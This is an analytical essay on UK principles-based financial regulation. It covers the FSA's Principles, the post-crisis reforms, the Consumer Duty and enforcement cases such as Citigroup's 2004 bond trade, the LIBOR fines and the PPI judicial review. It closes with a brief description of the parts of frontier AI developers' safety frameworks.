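The Canadian legal scholar Cristie Ford argues in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010) that a regulator using principles needs enough staff, reliable information about firms, the expertise to examine that information independently, and a healthy scepticism about what firms tell it. Without these, she argues, firms decide for themselves what the principles mean, and the system becomes self-regulation. The FSA division responsible for Northern Rock lost about twenty staff between 2004 and 2008, even though it was also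 working on Basel II and Treating Customers Fairly. ICAEW, an accountancy body, made a similar case in *In defence of principles* (2009), where it distinguished principles from light-touch regulation and called rigorous supervision essential.

These explanations are largely compatible. Turner's explains why the FSA thought it could manage with so few supervisors, and Ford's explains why having so few was especially dangerous under principles-based regulation. Ford's also has the advantage of accounting for failures in the United States, where regulation relied more on rules.

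### Detailed rules fared badly too

In 2004 the SEC allowed five large American investment banks to use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. This left a crucial judgment to the banks, even though the United States had a reputation for detailed rules. According to Ford, the SEC division overseeing the programme had only seven staff for it and went eighteen months without completing an inspection of the banks.

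Ordinary American banks had much closer supervision. More than thirty examiners from a single federal agency worked on site at a bank the size of Citibank, checking procedures and even individual loan files. A large British bank would have 10–20 supervisors even after the FSA's reforms, and none of them would be permanently on site. The FSA compared four countries in early 2009 and found no clear relationship between the style of supervision and the damage from the crisis:

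| Country | Style of bank supervision | Effect of the crisis by March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Intensive, more rule-based | Severe |
| Spain | Intensive, more rule-based | Milder |
| United Kingdom | Less intensive | Severe |
| Canada | Less intensive | Milder |

Four countries are too few to prove much, and the FSA had an interest in showing that the American method was no better. Spain's result also changed later, when many of its savings banks failed and the government needed European loans to rescue them in 2012. Canada's other advantages included a limit on banks' total borrowing and strict rules on mortgage insurance. The FSA thought these detailed rules might explain Canada's success better than its style of supervision did.

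The international rules on bank capital were detailed and numerical, and they failed badly. A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. The rules set minimum capital as a percentage of "risk-weighted" assets, in which safer loans count at less than their full value. Under Basel II, large banks could estimate many of these risks with their own models.

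Suppose a bank has £100 billion of loans and must hold capital equal to 8% of their weighted value. If its model gives the loans an average weight of 50%, it needs £4 billion of capital; at 20%, it needs £1.6 billion. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the weight is a judgment, like the interest rate in the old 90% test for leases. Here, only an expert with access to the bank's model can assess that judgment.

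The minimum was also too low. The later Basel III agreement requires a bank like RBS to hold high-quality capital of at least 9.5% of its risk-weighted assets in normal times, or face limits on its dividends. The FSA estimated that RBS had about 2% by the same definition at the end of 2007. Under the new rules, RBS could not have launched its bid for ABN AMRO, which supervisors relying on managers' judgment let through. A numerical rule would have stopped the takeover, but only if regulators had set a higher minimum before the crisis.

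Ford, who generally favours principles, similarly suggests that capital requirements may work better as bright-line rules, which limit complexity and take less of a regulator's time to enforce. Ford also points out that banks had sold many of the most harmful investments in private deals that were exempt from ordinary securities regulation. Regulators applied neither rules nor principles in those markets, so the crisis is weak evidence about how either would have worked there.

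### From the FSA to the Consumer Duty

After the crisis, the FSA began calling its approach "outcomes-focused". The rulebook kept its general character and all eleven principles, but supervision changed a great deal. The FSA planned to hire 280 more staff and to carry out full risk reviews of its most important firms at least every two years. It began to question banks' business models as well as their procedures. It also started interviewing candidates for senior positions, and according to Black it held 332 interviews and rejected 25 people between October 2008 and January 2010.

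This made supervision stricter but harder for outsiders to check. A journalist could have counted the FSA's meetings with Northern Rock if it had published a record of them, but nobody outside the FSA could easily tell whether its supervisors were judging a bank's strategy well.

In 2013 the government replaced the FSA with two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates conduct and the soundness of most smaller firms. The split was meant partly to keep attention on prudential risks in calm periods, when the FSA had tended to neglect them.

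The FCA returned to a broad principle for retail business with its Consumer Duty, which came into force in July 2023. The Duty added a twelfth principle, which requires a firm to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". This principle replaces Principle 6 where it applies. The Duty is a hybrid standard, because the FCA also wrote rules and long guidance on product design, price and value, customers' understanding, and customer support. A firm must monitor the results its customers get, and its board must review them at least once a year.

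Like Treating Customers Fairly, the Duty makes firms collect evidence about their own conduct, but it demands more. None of the six outcomes of 2006 mentioned price, whereas a firm must now be able to show that its prices are reasonable for what customers receive. Two assessors could disagree about whether a price is reasonable even with full access to the firm's costs and sales.

The FCA has begun to remove detailed rules on the grounds that the Duty covers the same risks. In 2025 it dropped a rule under which talking to a customer could oblige a mortgage lender to give formal advice. It also proposed to let insurers decide how often to review their products, instead of requiring a review at least every twelve months. An inspector can check the twelve-month rule from the dates on two documents. To check whether an insurer has chosen a suitable interval, the inspector has to understand the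 product, its customers and how quickly either might change.

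## Can a firm be fairly punished for breaching a general principle?

The FSA used its Principles to change how firms behaved, as in Treating Customers Fairly, but also to punish firms after something had gone wrong. Lawyers and firms objected that this was unfair, because a bank fined for lacking "due skill, care and diligence" may not learn what the phrase required until it is fined, whereas a driver can read a 55 mph limit before breaking it. Several contested cases show how sound the FSA's answer to this objection is.

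### What a breach can lead to

The Principles are binding rules, and Mr Justice Ouseley set out their legal status in the High Court case *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011). If a firm breached one, the FSA could censure it publicly, fine it, or ask a court to order it to stop or to pay back what it had gained. The FSA had to show that the firm was at fault, so a bad result for a customer was not enough.

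Someone who lost money because a firm broke an FSA rule could normally sue for damages. The law let the FSA exclude particular rules from this right, and the FSA excluded the Principles. It wanted to control how people interpreted them, and feared that lawsuits between customers and firms would determine their meaning instead.

A customer can still complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is "fair and reasonable" and at that time could award up to £100,000. A firm can challenge a fine before an independent tribunal, but few do. Most settle, and the regulator's reading of the Principle then stands untested by anyone else.

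### Could the firm have known?

In 1999 the FSA's chairman, Howard Davies, wrote to an association of investment banks that he expected few cases to rest on a Principle alone. Black describes the FSA's early assurances as amounting to a promise not to bring such cases at all. But the FSA also told a parliamentary committee in 1999 that it needed to be able to act against conduct that clearly violated a Principle, even if it broke no detailed rule.

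In June 2006 John Tiner, the FSA's chief executive, said the 1999 letter no longer reflected the FSA's position and that the FSA intended to bring more cases based only on Principles. Such cases made up 30% of its enforcement actions in 2006/07 and 44% in 2007/08.

Firms worried that the FSA would decide after the event what a Principle meant, sometimes under political pressure. Tiner accepted that a punishment was legitimate only if the firm could have predicted, at the time, that its conduct would breach a Principle. It was enough that the firm "would have realised the risks" if it had thought about the question, even if it had not actually known that its conduct would be a breach.

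Black and colleagues doubted that Tiner's test protected firms enough. Suppose a lender wants to charge a new fee, takes careful legal advice on whether the fee treats customers fairly, and concludes that it does. The FSA later disagrees. Because the question was hard, the lender probably knew the FSA might disagree, so a strict reading of the test would let the FSA fine it. Black and colleagues suggested a defence for firms that had taken all reasonable steps to interpret and apply a Principle in good faith. Under that defence, the lender might have to drop the fee but would not face a penalty.

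They also gave two examples of firms that had reason to feel ambushed. In 2007 the FSA based a case against the Nationwide Building Society on its failure to follow an FSA report on information security, although the report was not formal guidance. In an earlier case, the FSA penalised Deutsche Bank under rules that did not apply to the transaction, because the bank's own policy was to follow them. If a regulator can punish firms for missing standards they set voluntarily, firms have a reason to set lower ones.

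### Citigroup's bond trade

The FSA's *Final Notice* (2005) to Citigroup's London trading company shows how a regulator can prove a breach of a very general requirement. MTS was an electronic market where dealers had to display firm prices for government bonds for part of each day. Citigroup's traders noticed that they could sell a huge quantity of bonds at these prices before the dealers could react. For this strategy, which they nicknamed "Dr Evil", they reconfigured their software to send many orders at once.

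On the morning of 2 August 2004, Citigroup's traders bought 66,214 futures contracts, whose prices move closely with those of the bonds. They then sold €11.3 billion of bonds on MTS in 18 seconds, close to a normal day's trading. The amount that dealers were offering to trade in those bonds fell from about €12.4 billion at 10:25, a few minutes before the sale, to €195 million at 10:35. Some dealers stayed away for up to three days. About an hour after the sale, Citigroup bought back €3.8 billion of bonds at lower prices.

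The FSA found breaches of Principle 2, on skill, care and diligence, and Principle 3, on organising and controlling the business. It took away the £9.96 million profit and added a £4 million penalty. The evidence came from Citigroup's own e-mails and from records of orders and prices:

- The senior manager who approved the trade had been told to expect a position equivalent to 25,000–40,000 futures contracts. The traders built one equivalent to about 55,000.
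- The traders assumed that 20–30% of their orders would fail, without any sound basis, and so sold far more than they needed to.
- Nobody had consulted the bank's compliance, legal or independent risk staff.
- Two weeks earlier, one trader had written an e-mail listing the strategy's possible side effects, which included driving some smaller dealers out of the market. Not all of the traders who carried out the strategy had seen it.

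These facts make the finding of carelessness convincing. The FSA did not find that Citigroup had meant to disrupt the market, or even that it had been reckless. In *FSA Fine on Citigroup is total nonsense*, Varma objected that the FSA had imposed a penalty without having to prove any serious charge, such as market manipulation. A Principle allows this, because carelessness is easier to prove than manipulation. But a regulator that proves only carelessness should set the penalty for carelessness alone, and most of Citigroup's payment was profit from the trade rather than a penalty.

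Black and colleagues complained instead that the FSA had turned a duty of care into a duty not to disrupt the market, which might not have survived public consultation if the FSA had proposed it as a rule. The FSA's wording was narrower, since it blamed Citigroup for not properly considering the risk of disruption. But the FSA did not explain how large a trade a careful bank could make, and GlobalCapital's *FSA sends confusing signal with 14m Citigroup fine* reported that the notice did little to clear up the ambiguity surrounding the trade.

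Citigroup did not take the case to the tribunal, so the FSA's interpretation of its own Principles stood. A separate appeals board at MTS later reached a similar view under the market's own regulations, finding that Citigroup had shown a lack of professionalism, according to Mondo Visione's *MTS Wise Men Committee (Appeals Board, Collegio Di Probiviri)* (2005). The regulation it applied was also general, requiring fairness, honesty, professionalism and diligence. This is modest evidence that two assessors can agree about a vague standard when the facts are clear, though the board ruled after the FSA had published its findings.

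A numerical rule would have caught the trade, but nobody had thought of it beforehand. Two days afterwards, MTS introduced an emergency limit of €1 billion in any two minutes, or 20% of a recent average if that was higher. Traders could have stayed under the limit by selling in small batches, but the dealers would then have had time to withdraw their prices, and the strategy would have failed. MTS removed the limit after five weeks.

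Rules on computerised trading have since become more specific. In May 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the same Citigroup company £33.88 million for failures in its trading controls (*Final Notice*, 2024). It relied on a specific rule about algorithmic trading and on three general requirements, including one on skill, care and diligence. Even the specific rule requires "effective" systems and controls, so applying it still takes judgment.

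### The LIBOR fines

LIBOR was a set of interest rates that lenders around the world used in loans and derivatives. Each day, a panel of banks submitted the rate at which each thought it could borrow from other banks. The organisers discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest. If 16 banks took part and one of the middle eight raised its figure by 0.04 percentage points while staying in that group, LIBOR rose by 0.005 percentage points. On a $10 billion contract, that rise was worth about $125,000 over three months.

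In June 2012 the FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million. Its derivatives traders had asked the staff who submitted the bank's rates for figures that would help their own trades. During the financial crisis, Barclays had also submitted low rates to avoid looking short of money. E-mails and other messages established what the traders had asked for. The FSA fined UBS £160 million that December and the Royal Bank of Scotland £87.5 million in February 2013.

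Submitting a LIBOR rate was not yet a regulated activity, and the FSA had no detailed rules on how to do it. It therefore relied on its Principles, including Principle 5, which requires "proper standards of market conduct". Barclays settled, so no tribunal decided whether the FSA had interpreted the Principles correctly.

The fair-notice objection is weak for LIBOR. A bank estimating its borrowing costs does not need a detailed rule to know that it should not change the estimate to suit its traders. But a rule could easily have prohibited this, and the authorities brought LIBOR submissions under specific regulation in April 2013. The FSA had left a gap in its rules, and the Principles let it punish conduct that had already taken place.

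### Legal & General and the problem of proof

Citigroup and Barclays left detailed records of what their traders did. It is much harder to prove what thousands of customers understood when they bought a financial product, as the FSA found when the insurer Legal & General challenged a £1.1 million fine.

The Legal & General case concerned endowment mortgages. A borrower paid only the interest on a home loan and put money into an investment policy meant to repay the loan at the end. If the investments did badly, the borrower could still owe money. The FSA alleged that between 1997 and 1999 Legal & General had poor sales procedures and sold these policies to cautious customers who did not accept or understand this risk. The FSA relied on detailed rules and also on an earlier regulator's general principles, including duties to act with skill and care and to give customers the information they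 needed.

In *Legal & General Assurance Society Limited v The Financial Services Authority* (2005), the Financial Services and Markets Tribunal heard the whole case afresh. It explained that the FSA had to prove each breach on the balance of probabilities, with stronger evidence for more serious allegations. It judged the insurer by the standards of 1997–1999, not by what people had learned since. Both are important protections against hindsight, but applying them took a hearing of over five weeks, involving about 40,000 pages of documents, 13 customers and eight experts.

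Professional Adviser reported that the FSA's evidence of mis-selling came from a review of 250 sales by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which classed 60 as mis-sold. If those figures were right and the sample was representative, Legal & General would have mis-sold about 9,800 of the 41,000 policies it sold to cautious customers. The tribunal examined the 60 cases itself and, according to *L and G's Fight Against FSA Continues* (2005), found eight proven, 14 possible, 25 too unclear to decide and 13 unlikely. Eight out of 250 would suggest about 1,300 mis-sold policies, although some of the unclear cases may also have been mis-sold.

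The tribunal agreed that there had been some mis-selling but decided that the sample was too small to show it was widespread, according to Professional Adviser's *Endowment row tribunal knocks both L&G and FSA*. The FSA had more success with its case on L&G's procedures, which it could check from forms, training materials and written guidance. MPA's *FSA to give thought to its case handling following L&G judgement* reported the FSA's announcement that the tribunal had upheld this part of its case. The tribunal cut the fine to £575,000 and criticised the FSA's own procedures, according to Insurance Age's *FSA procedures criticised by tribunal*.

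A more precise rule would have helped with only part of this. The regulator could have required every customer to sign a warning that the policy might not repay the loan, and an inspector could then have checked for the signature. But a signature does not prove that the customer understood the warning, or that the policy was suitable. The tribunal's main difficulty was a lack of evidence about conversations from years earlier, which would remain a problem under any rule that depended on what the customer understood.

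### Can a Principle require more than the rules?

Payment protection insurance (PPI) raised a different question, because the FSA did have detailed rules on selling it. In August 2010 the FSA told firms how to handle complaints about past sales. It published a list of common failings and linked them to the Principles as well as the rules. The British Bankers' Association asked the High Court to declare this unlawful.

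Mr Justice Ouseley rejected the banks' argument that customers could not receive compensation for a breach of the Principles because they could not sue for one. The law removed only the right to sue, and the ombudsman had a duty to decide what was fair. In his view, it would be unlawful for the ombudsman to ignore the Principles when making that decision.

The banks' other main argument was that the FSA had already decided what the Principles required when it wrote detailed rules on insurance sales, so a firm that followed those rules should be safe. One rule required a seller to provide a written summary of the policy and tell the customer it was important to read it. The rules did not cover how the seller described the policy in conversation. The FSA said a seller who talked about the benefits also had to give a fair account of the drawbacks.

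One common drawback was the small refund for repaying a loan early. Suppose a borrower paid £3,000 in advance for five years of cover and repaid the loan after one year. The borrower might expect £2,400 back for the four unused years, but many policies refunded much less. A bank could state the refund terms in the written summary and never mention them in the conversation.

The judge accepted that the FSA was asking for more than its detailed rules required, and held that this was lawful. He called the Principles the "ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added". They could not contradict a specific rule by requiring something it prohibited, but they could add to it. A firm therefore cannot treat a detailed rule as a safe harbour unless the regulator has clearly made it one.

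The FSA gave three examples of sales the banks' argument might permit, which show why the judge was persuaded. No specific rule prohibited a firm from selling PPI to someone it knew could never make a claim, or from selling, without advice, a policy that cost more than it could ever pay out. A firm could also sell a policy with a poor refund to a customer it knew was likely to refinance the loan soon. The banks replied that the duty of integrity already covered the worst cases and that the FSA could write more rules. But new rules would not have helped people who had already bought policies, whereas the Principles had applied to these sales since 2005.

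The judge pointed out that the FSA had always told firms in its handbook that the detailed rules did not exhaust the Principles. Firms therefore had notice that following the rules might not be enough, but not of exactly what else the FSA would expect. The banks did not pursue an argument about legal certainty, so the judgment does not settle how predictable a Principle must be before a regulator can fine a firm for breaching it.

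The judge also did not decide whether any particular sale was a breach. The FSA had drawn up its list of common failings from its own reviews and enforcement work, and it conceded during the case that such a failing did not automatically prove a breach. Firms, and then the ombudsman, had to examine each sale. The ombudsman had upheld 89% of PPI complaints in the year to March 2009. The judge added that an ombudsman who found against a firm that had followed all the specific rules would have to explain why, and he doubted that some of the decisions he had seen gave adequate reasons.

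Fountain Court Chambers' *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) put the estimated cost of the FSA's measures at £1.1–3.2 billion. After the court's decision, banks eventually paid tens of billions, partly because far more customers complained than expected. Individual customers could not sue for a breach of a Principle, but breaches cost the banks more through the complaints system than any fine did.

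### Integrity and the chief executive

General requirements also apply to individuals, who often have more reason than firms to fight a case because a ban can end their careers. In June 2025 the Upper Tribunal, which replaced the earlier financial tribunal, ruled on the case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. In 2019 he had approved a letter from Barclays to the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The letter said the two men had not been close and their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank in 2015.

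The FCA accused Staley of acting without integrity, and he argued that he had not meant to mislead anyone. The tribunal compared the letter with his e-mails and evidence of later contact, and heard him testify. It upheld the FCA's ban on his holding senior positions in finance but reduced the fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million.

The dates of contact were facts that a precise rule against false statements could have covered. Whether two people are "close" is a matter of opinion, and so is whether someone who approves a misleading description lacks integrity. In this case, the accused could explain himself to judges who did not work for the regulator. Citigroup and Barclays gave up that protection when they accepted their fines.

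### Does punishment turn principles into rules?

Black warns that principles will not last if a regulator punishes every minor breach. A firm that has to interpret a principle always risks reaching a different answer from the regulator. If each mistake leads to a fine, the firm will demand exact instructions, and the regulator will end up with a detailed rulebook again. The regulator can reduce this danger by giving guidance, so that firms make fewer mistakes, or by treating honest mistakes leniently.

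The cases here do not test this warning directly, because none of them concerned a minor breach. The FSA's fines rose by 53% in 2009–10, and in 2010 it introduced a policy of basing them on up to 20% of a firm's revenue from the business concerned. Yet the Principles remained in force, and the FCA later added another. Large fines for serious misconduct therefore seem compatible with a principles-based rulebook. The authorities did write specific rules after the LIBOR scandal, but to close a gap it had exposed, not because firms feared fines for small mistakes.

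Better evidence supports the first part of Black's argument, that uncertainty about punishment makes firms treat everything as a rule. Black and colleagues found that most firms already followed FSA guidance as though it were binding, although the FSA said it was not. Cases like Nationwide's gave firms good reason to treat the guidance this way.

Leniency also weakens deterrence, as in Schantl and Wagenhofer's model. A regulator can satisfy both concerns by punishing heavily when no reasonable reading of the principle would allow the conduct, as with the LIBOR traders' requests, and by ordering a correction without a fine when a firm has made an honest mistake despite taking care, as the lender with the new fee did. But the regulator then has to judge whether the firm was careful and honest, as well as whether it complied. An outsider who sees only that the firm escaped a fine cannot tell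 whether the regulator was fair or weak.

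## How do regulators and firms settle what a principle means?

Few disputes over a principle reach a court or tribunal. More often, a supervisor asks a firm how it applies the principle, the firm explains, and the two work towards an answer they can both accept. Black calls these repeated exchanges "regulatory conversations". Both sides give reasons, and consultants and other advisers often take part.

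Suppose an insurer renews its customers' policies automatically each year at a higher price, and its supervisor asks whether this treats them fairly. The insurer replies that every customer gets a letter four weeks in advance. The supervisor asks how many read it. The insurer finds that many don't, so it starts printing the old and new prices side by side on the first page. Both have interpreted "fairly" by asking what the principle is for and what happens to customers under each reading, rather than by analysing the word. Black thinks this approach is one reason many lawyers dislike principles. Lawyers learn to read texts by established canons and to follow precedent, whereas a regulator may decide each case on its merits.

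In Black's account, a principle's goal limits which readings the regulator and the firm can agree on, and a final arbiter (the regulator, an ombudsman or a court) resolves disputes.

Over time, regulators and firms can become an "interpretive community", whose members understand a vague phrase in the same way. Black's example is AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. Many of its rules were principles, and each company had to retain a nominated adviser who explained how to apply them. The rules didn't specify how much of a company's stock had to be available to the public when it joined, but people in the market knew that the exchange expected at least 10%. Newcomers can unsettle such a community, and in 2007 the exchange restated its rules to spell out some of the unwritten understandings.

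### Interpretive risk

Black uses the term "interpretive risk" for the danger that the final arbiter will reject a firm's reading of a principle. Guidance makes firms less likely to misread a principle, and lenient treatment of reasonable mistakes means less serious consequences when they do.

Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that the regulator will reject its reading of a principle and fine it £1 million, an expected cost of £100,000. If guidance cuts the chance to 4%, the expected cost falls to £40,000. Alternatively, the regulator could promise that a firm that took reasonable care will only have to correct its mistake, at a cost of £200,000. With the chance of rejection still at 10%, the expected cost falls to £20,000, although the firm knows no more about what the principle means.

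Black and colleagues distinguish certainty, which means everyone understands a rule the same way, from predictability, which means firms know how the regulator will respond. They suspect that firms complaining about uncertainty are often worried about unpredictable punishment. Leniency can reduce that worry, but it doesn't help a customer or journalist tell whether a firm has complied. Published guidance at least gives them something to compare the firm's conduct with.

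### Where firms learn what the regulator expects

Supervisory visits can produce the most specific answers, because the supervisor can examine a particular product and the reasons behind it. These answers are useful to the firm only if the regulator stands by them. Black and colleagues therefore wanted FSA supervisors to commit to a view on whether a firm's reading of a principle was acceptable, and enforcement staff to respect that judgment later. Firms thought the FSA's policy staff were much more willing to discuss such questions than its supervisors and enforcers were.

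The FSA could reach many firms at once with a "Dear CEO" letter, though the status of these letters was uncertain. The FSA stated in its handbook that guidance was not binding, but in January 2007 it proposed that it could take guidance, including informal guidance in letters and speeches, into account when deciding whether to punish a firm.

Regulators can explain a principle even more quickly in speeches. The FSA explained much of Treating Customers Fairly in speeches and miscellaneous papers, which Black calls a "verbal outpouring". Compliance staff and lawyers searched every speech for hints of a change in approach. The extra communication made them less sure what the FSA wanted, because they could never be certain they had found everything relevant.

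Published enforcement cases show how the regulator applied a principle to real events. The FSA maintained that even settled cases had "precedent value". Black and colleagues object that a settlement is a compromise, often published with limited facts, so it may be a poor guide for a firm in different circumstances. Black (2007), in *Principles based regulation*, also rejects the comparison some people make between this use of cases and the common law, in which judges develop broad principles case by case. Black argues that the common law relies on strict rules of precedent and on people with the legal training to follow them.

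### Guidance from trade associations

Trade associations had long written guidance for their members, and in November 2006 the FSA proposed to recognise some of it formally. According to Compliance Monitor's *Industry guidance to receive FSA seal of approval*, the FSA considered three kinds of status. A safe harbour would have required the FSA to consult and then change its handbook. A "sturdy breakwater" would bind only the FSA, and "implicit recognition" would have no legal effect. The FSA preferred the breakwater, and the scheme started in September 2007, according to Wired-Gov's *Industry Guidance key role in Principles-Based Regulation* (2007).

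The FSA described confirmed industry guidance as a "shield" but not a "sword". For example, confirmed guidance might advise mortgage lenders to telephone borrowers within ten days of a missed payment. A lender that calls after eight days can cite the guidance in its defence if the FSA later objects to the delay. If another lender writes to its borrowers instead, the FSA can't treat the missing call as a breach, but the lender may still have to show that its own method is fair.

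The FCA, which took over the scheme, promises not to act against behaviour that it considers in line with confirmed guidance current at the time. Confirmation does not affect the rights of third parties, so it doesn't protect a firm from its customers' claims. Under the FCA's *Confirmation criteria*, the guidance must be public and free, and its writers can't present it as the definitive way to comply. The FCA wants firms to keep using their own judgment.

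Industry guidance also let the FSA cut its money-laundering rules to two pages. A bank unsure what proof of identity to accept from a new customer would consult guidance from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, an industry body, instead of the FSA's handbook. Black considers the cut worthwhile but calls it "low hanging fruit", because the old rules had mainly repeated either legislation or the group's guidance. Firms still had much the same detail to follow, so the example is weak evidence that principles reduce the total amount of detail.

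The FSA was more ambitious with "soft commissions", where a fund manager sends clients' trades to a broker and receives research or other services in return. Different parts of the industry disagreed about the practice, and the FSA required their representatives to agree on guidance.

### Do satisfied customers prove that a product was suitable?

One of the six outcomes of Treating Customers Fairly was that any advice should suit the customer's circumstances. The FSA's progress report *TCF* (2008) says firms had until March 2008 to have information or measures in place to test whether they were treating customers fairly. Many already surveyed their customers and argued that high satisfaction was evidence of suitable sales.

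Suppose a bank advises 100 retired customers to buy a share fund and surveys them a year later. Share prices have risen, and 90 of the customers say they are satisfied. The bank then checks its files and finds that the fund was unsuitable for 25 of the 100, because they needed their money back within two years or could not afford a loss. Twenty of these 25 are among the satisfied customers, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The survey mostly measures how the fund has performed, so if share prices fall next year, many of the other 75 may become dissatisfied too, although the fund was suitable for them when they bought it.

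The FSA interpreted the principle in light of its purpose when it rejected satisfaction surveys because customers can't judge such products for themselves. Customers need the principle's protection partly because they can't judge the advice reliably, so their opinions can't be the main proof that a firm has complied. Customers' opinions are better evidence about things they can judge. Nursing-home residents know whether they like the food, which helped Australian inspectors to agree, and a bank's customers know whether they had trouble making a complaint.

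Other measures had similar faults. Out-Law News reported that some firms could show that they answered every complaint promptly but not that they answered it fairly. Black and colleagues describe a government target that required English councils to make sure a certain proportion of the rubbish they collected was recyclable. The councils sorted out the recyclable rubbish and then burned it, which met the target as worded, and the government had to change the target. If the FSA had accepted satisfaction scores as proof, a bank could similarly have surveyed its customers on the day of the sale, before any of them could lose money.

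The FSA won the dispute because it was the one deciding whether a firm's evidence was good enough. It planned to test outcomes directly as well as review firms' own information. Outsiders could learn from the dispute that a satisfaction survey was not enough evidence, but they would still need the customers' files to check whether a particular bank had given suitable advice.

### Black's paradoxes

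Black identified seven paradoxes of principles-based regulation in 2008. One is that principles can make communication harder as well as easier, as the large number of speeches illustrates. Another is that a generally worded principle can acquire a precise meaning in practice, as AIM's 10% expectation illustrates. The regulator may prefer a fixed figure because supervisors then don't have to think through every case, but the rulebook no longer shows what they require.

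Principles also give firms freedom that they may not use. A firm unsure what the regulator will accept tends to behave cautiously or copy others. Treating Customers Fairly created a lot of work for consultants, who sold similar systems to many firms. Black heard anecdotes of an "arms race" in which financial institutions bought increasingly expensive systems. Black suggests that uniform practices spread, but offers this only as a reasonable guess because there was no detailed research on what firms had done.

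Too much punishment can turn principles back into rules, but principles lose credibility if nobody enforces them. The FSA's predecessor had required firms to know their customers and recommend suitable products. It later used these broad requirements to make firms review years of pension sales, although it had taken no action while the mis-selling was going on. Firms accused it of changing the requirements retrospectively. It persisted because it was determined and had some political support, but a weaker regulator might have given in. When regulators and firms rely on conversation to settle what a principle means, firms can easily mistake the regulator's silence for approval.

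Principles can strengthen a firm's compliance staff or overload them. A compliance officer can tell a sales manager that a rule prohibits something, but has to argue about what a principle means. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC, 30% of financial institutions said that their boards did not fully accept or understand compliance, and that this was a significant hurdle. More than 40% said their systems for managing operational risks, including legal and compliance risks, were much less developed than those for market or credit risk.

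Black's ethical paradox follows from interpretive risk. Principles are supposed to make managers ask what is right, but once a firm estimates the chance and cost of misreading a principle, as in the example with the £1 million fine, breaking it becomes an option. Consultants advised firms to decide how much of this risk to accept, and the FSA itself encouraged a "risk based" approach to money laundering. Managers may then ask whether they are likely to get away with a breach. Firms make the same calculation under detailed rules, and Black considers it unclear whether principles make the problem worse.

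The final paradox is that regulators and firms can build trust by working out a principle together, but they need some trust before they can start. A firm that expects punishment won't describe its doubts openly, and a regulator that expects evasion won't accept the firm's reading. After the financial crisis, the FSA became much more sceptical of senior managers. Black thought this loss of trust might end principles-based supervision, even though the Principles stayed in the rulebook.

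### What outsiders can see

Regulatory conversations can help a regulator and a firm agree on what a principle means, and they can leave the final decision to someone other than the firm. But if the two settle the meaning in private, nobody else can check whether the firm complies with it.

A requirement can develop without appearing in the rulebook, as mystery shopping did. In 2007 Black and colleagues wrote that the FSA had not mandated it, but that firms found it was gradually becoming a requirement in practice, along with the use of customer focus groups to design products. By 2010 Black was describing mystery shopping as mandatory. The FSA also gave its supervisors internal guidance to keep their decisions consistent, but firms could not easily see what it contained.

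Firms also had unequal access to the FSA. It assigned individual supervisors to the firms it considered most important, while most firms contacted it mainly through a call centre. A large bank could therefore explain its business and argue for its reading of a principle, but a small broker had to rely on published material. This gave large firms a chance to shape what the principles meant, although Black and colleagues don't show that these firms got more favourable readings. Being large did not guarantee contact, as the FSA's neglect of Northern Rock showed.

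Consumers rarely take part in these conversations, according to Black. A regulator that hears mainly from firms may gradually adopt their view of what is reasonable, a process known as regulatory capture. Guidance written by trade associations increases this danger because their job is to represent their members. Black and colleagues also warn that trade associations could become part of the regulator's machinery and stop representing the industry properly.

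The FSA's rejection of satisfaction surveys and the industry's complaints are both evidence that a regulator can discuss what a principle means with firms without being captured by them. In 2008 the Financial Services Practitioner Panel, which represented firms' views to the FSA, said that detailed and prescriptive supervision was still normal in several areas. It also saw no regular evidence that firms benefited from showing that they had taken reasonable steps. However, firms can dislike their regulator's paperwork and still have a great deal of influence over the regulator on larger questions.

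Black and colleagues suggest that the FSA could be more open about its internal guidance and link each principle in the handbook to all the relevant letters, cases and industry codes. They also suggest that it could consult the public and analyse costs and benefits before using a principle to change an industry's behaviour, as it had to do before making a new rule. The scheme for confirming industry guidance did not separately require either step, though trade associations had to show that they had considered the effects on consumers, and the FSA could tell them to consult particular groups. Black and colleagues also propose that the Consumer Panel, which represented consumers to the FSA, should be able to submit its own interpretation of a principle in enforcement cases.

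Black and colleagues did not test these proposals. The IASB's published agenda decisions show that a standard-setter can answer individual questions in public and give reasons. But firms tend to treat each new document as binding, and the collection can become as long and confusing as the rules it was meant to replace.

An appeal to an independent tribunal can also make an interpretation public. Black and colleagues doubt that the tribunal for financial cases was the best body to interpret the Principles, because it heard few cases and took no part in the regular discussions between the FSA and the industry. That distance helps outsiders, because judges who weren't in the private discussions have to rely on the evidence and arguments presented to them, and they publish their reasons, as in the Legal & General case. But appeals mostly correct interpretations that are too strict, because a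 regulator and a firm that agree on one that is too lenient have no reason to appeal.

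## How much of a frontier AI safety framework can be checked today?

The FSA wrote principles for the firms it supervised, whereas a frontier AI developer writes its own safety framework, decides what it means, and can change it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers with such frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

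### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks start with capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would mean a model needed stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Evaluations test whether a model is near a threshold. For the weapons threshold, testers might compare how well students plan a harmless laboratory procedure with and without the model.

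Safeguards are the protections a developer applies once a model is capable enough to need them. Anthropic's include security measures against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Decision procedures specify who weighs the evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. An amendment clause sets out how the framework can change. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

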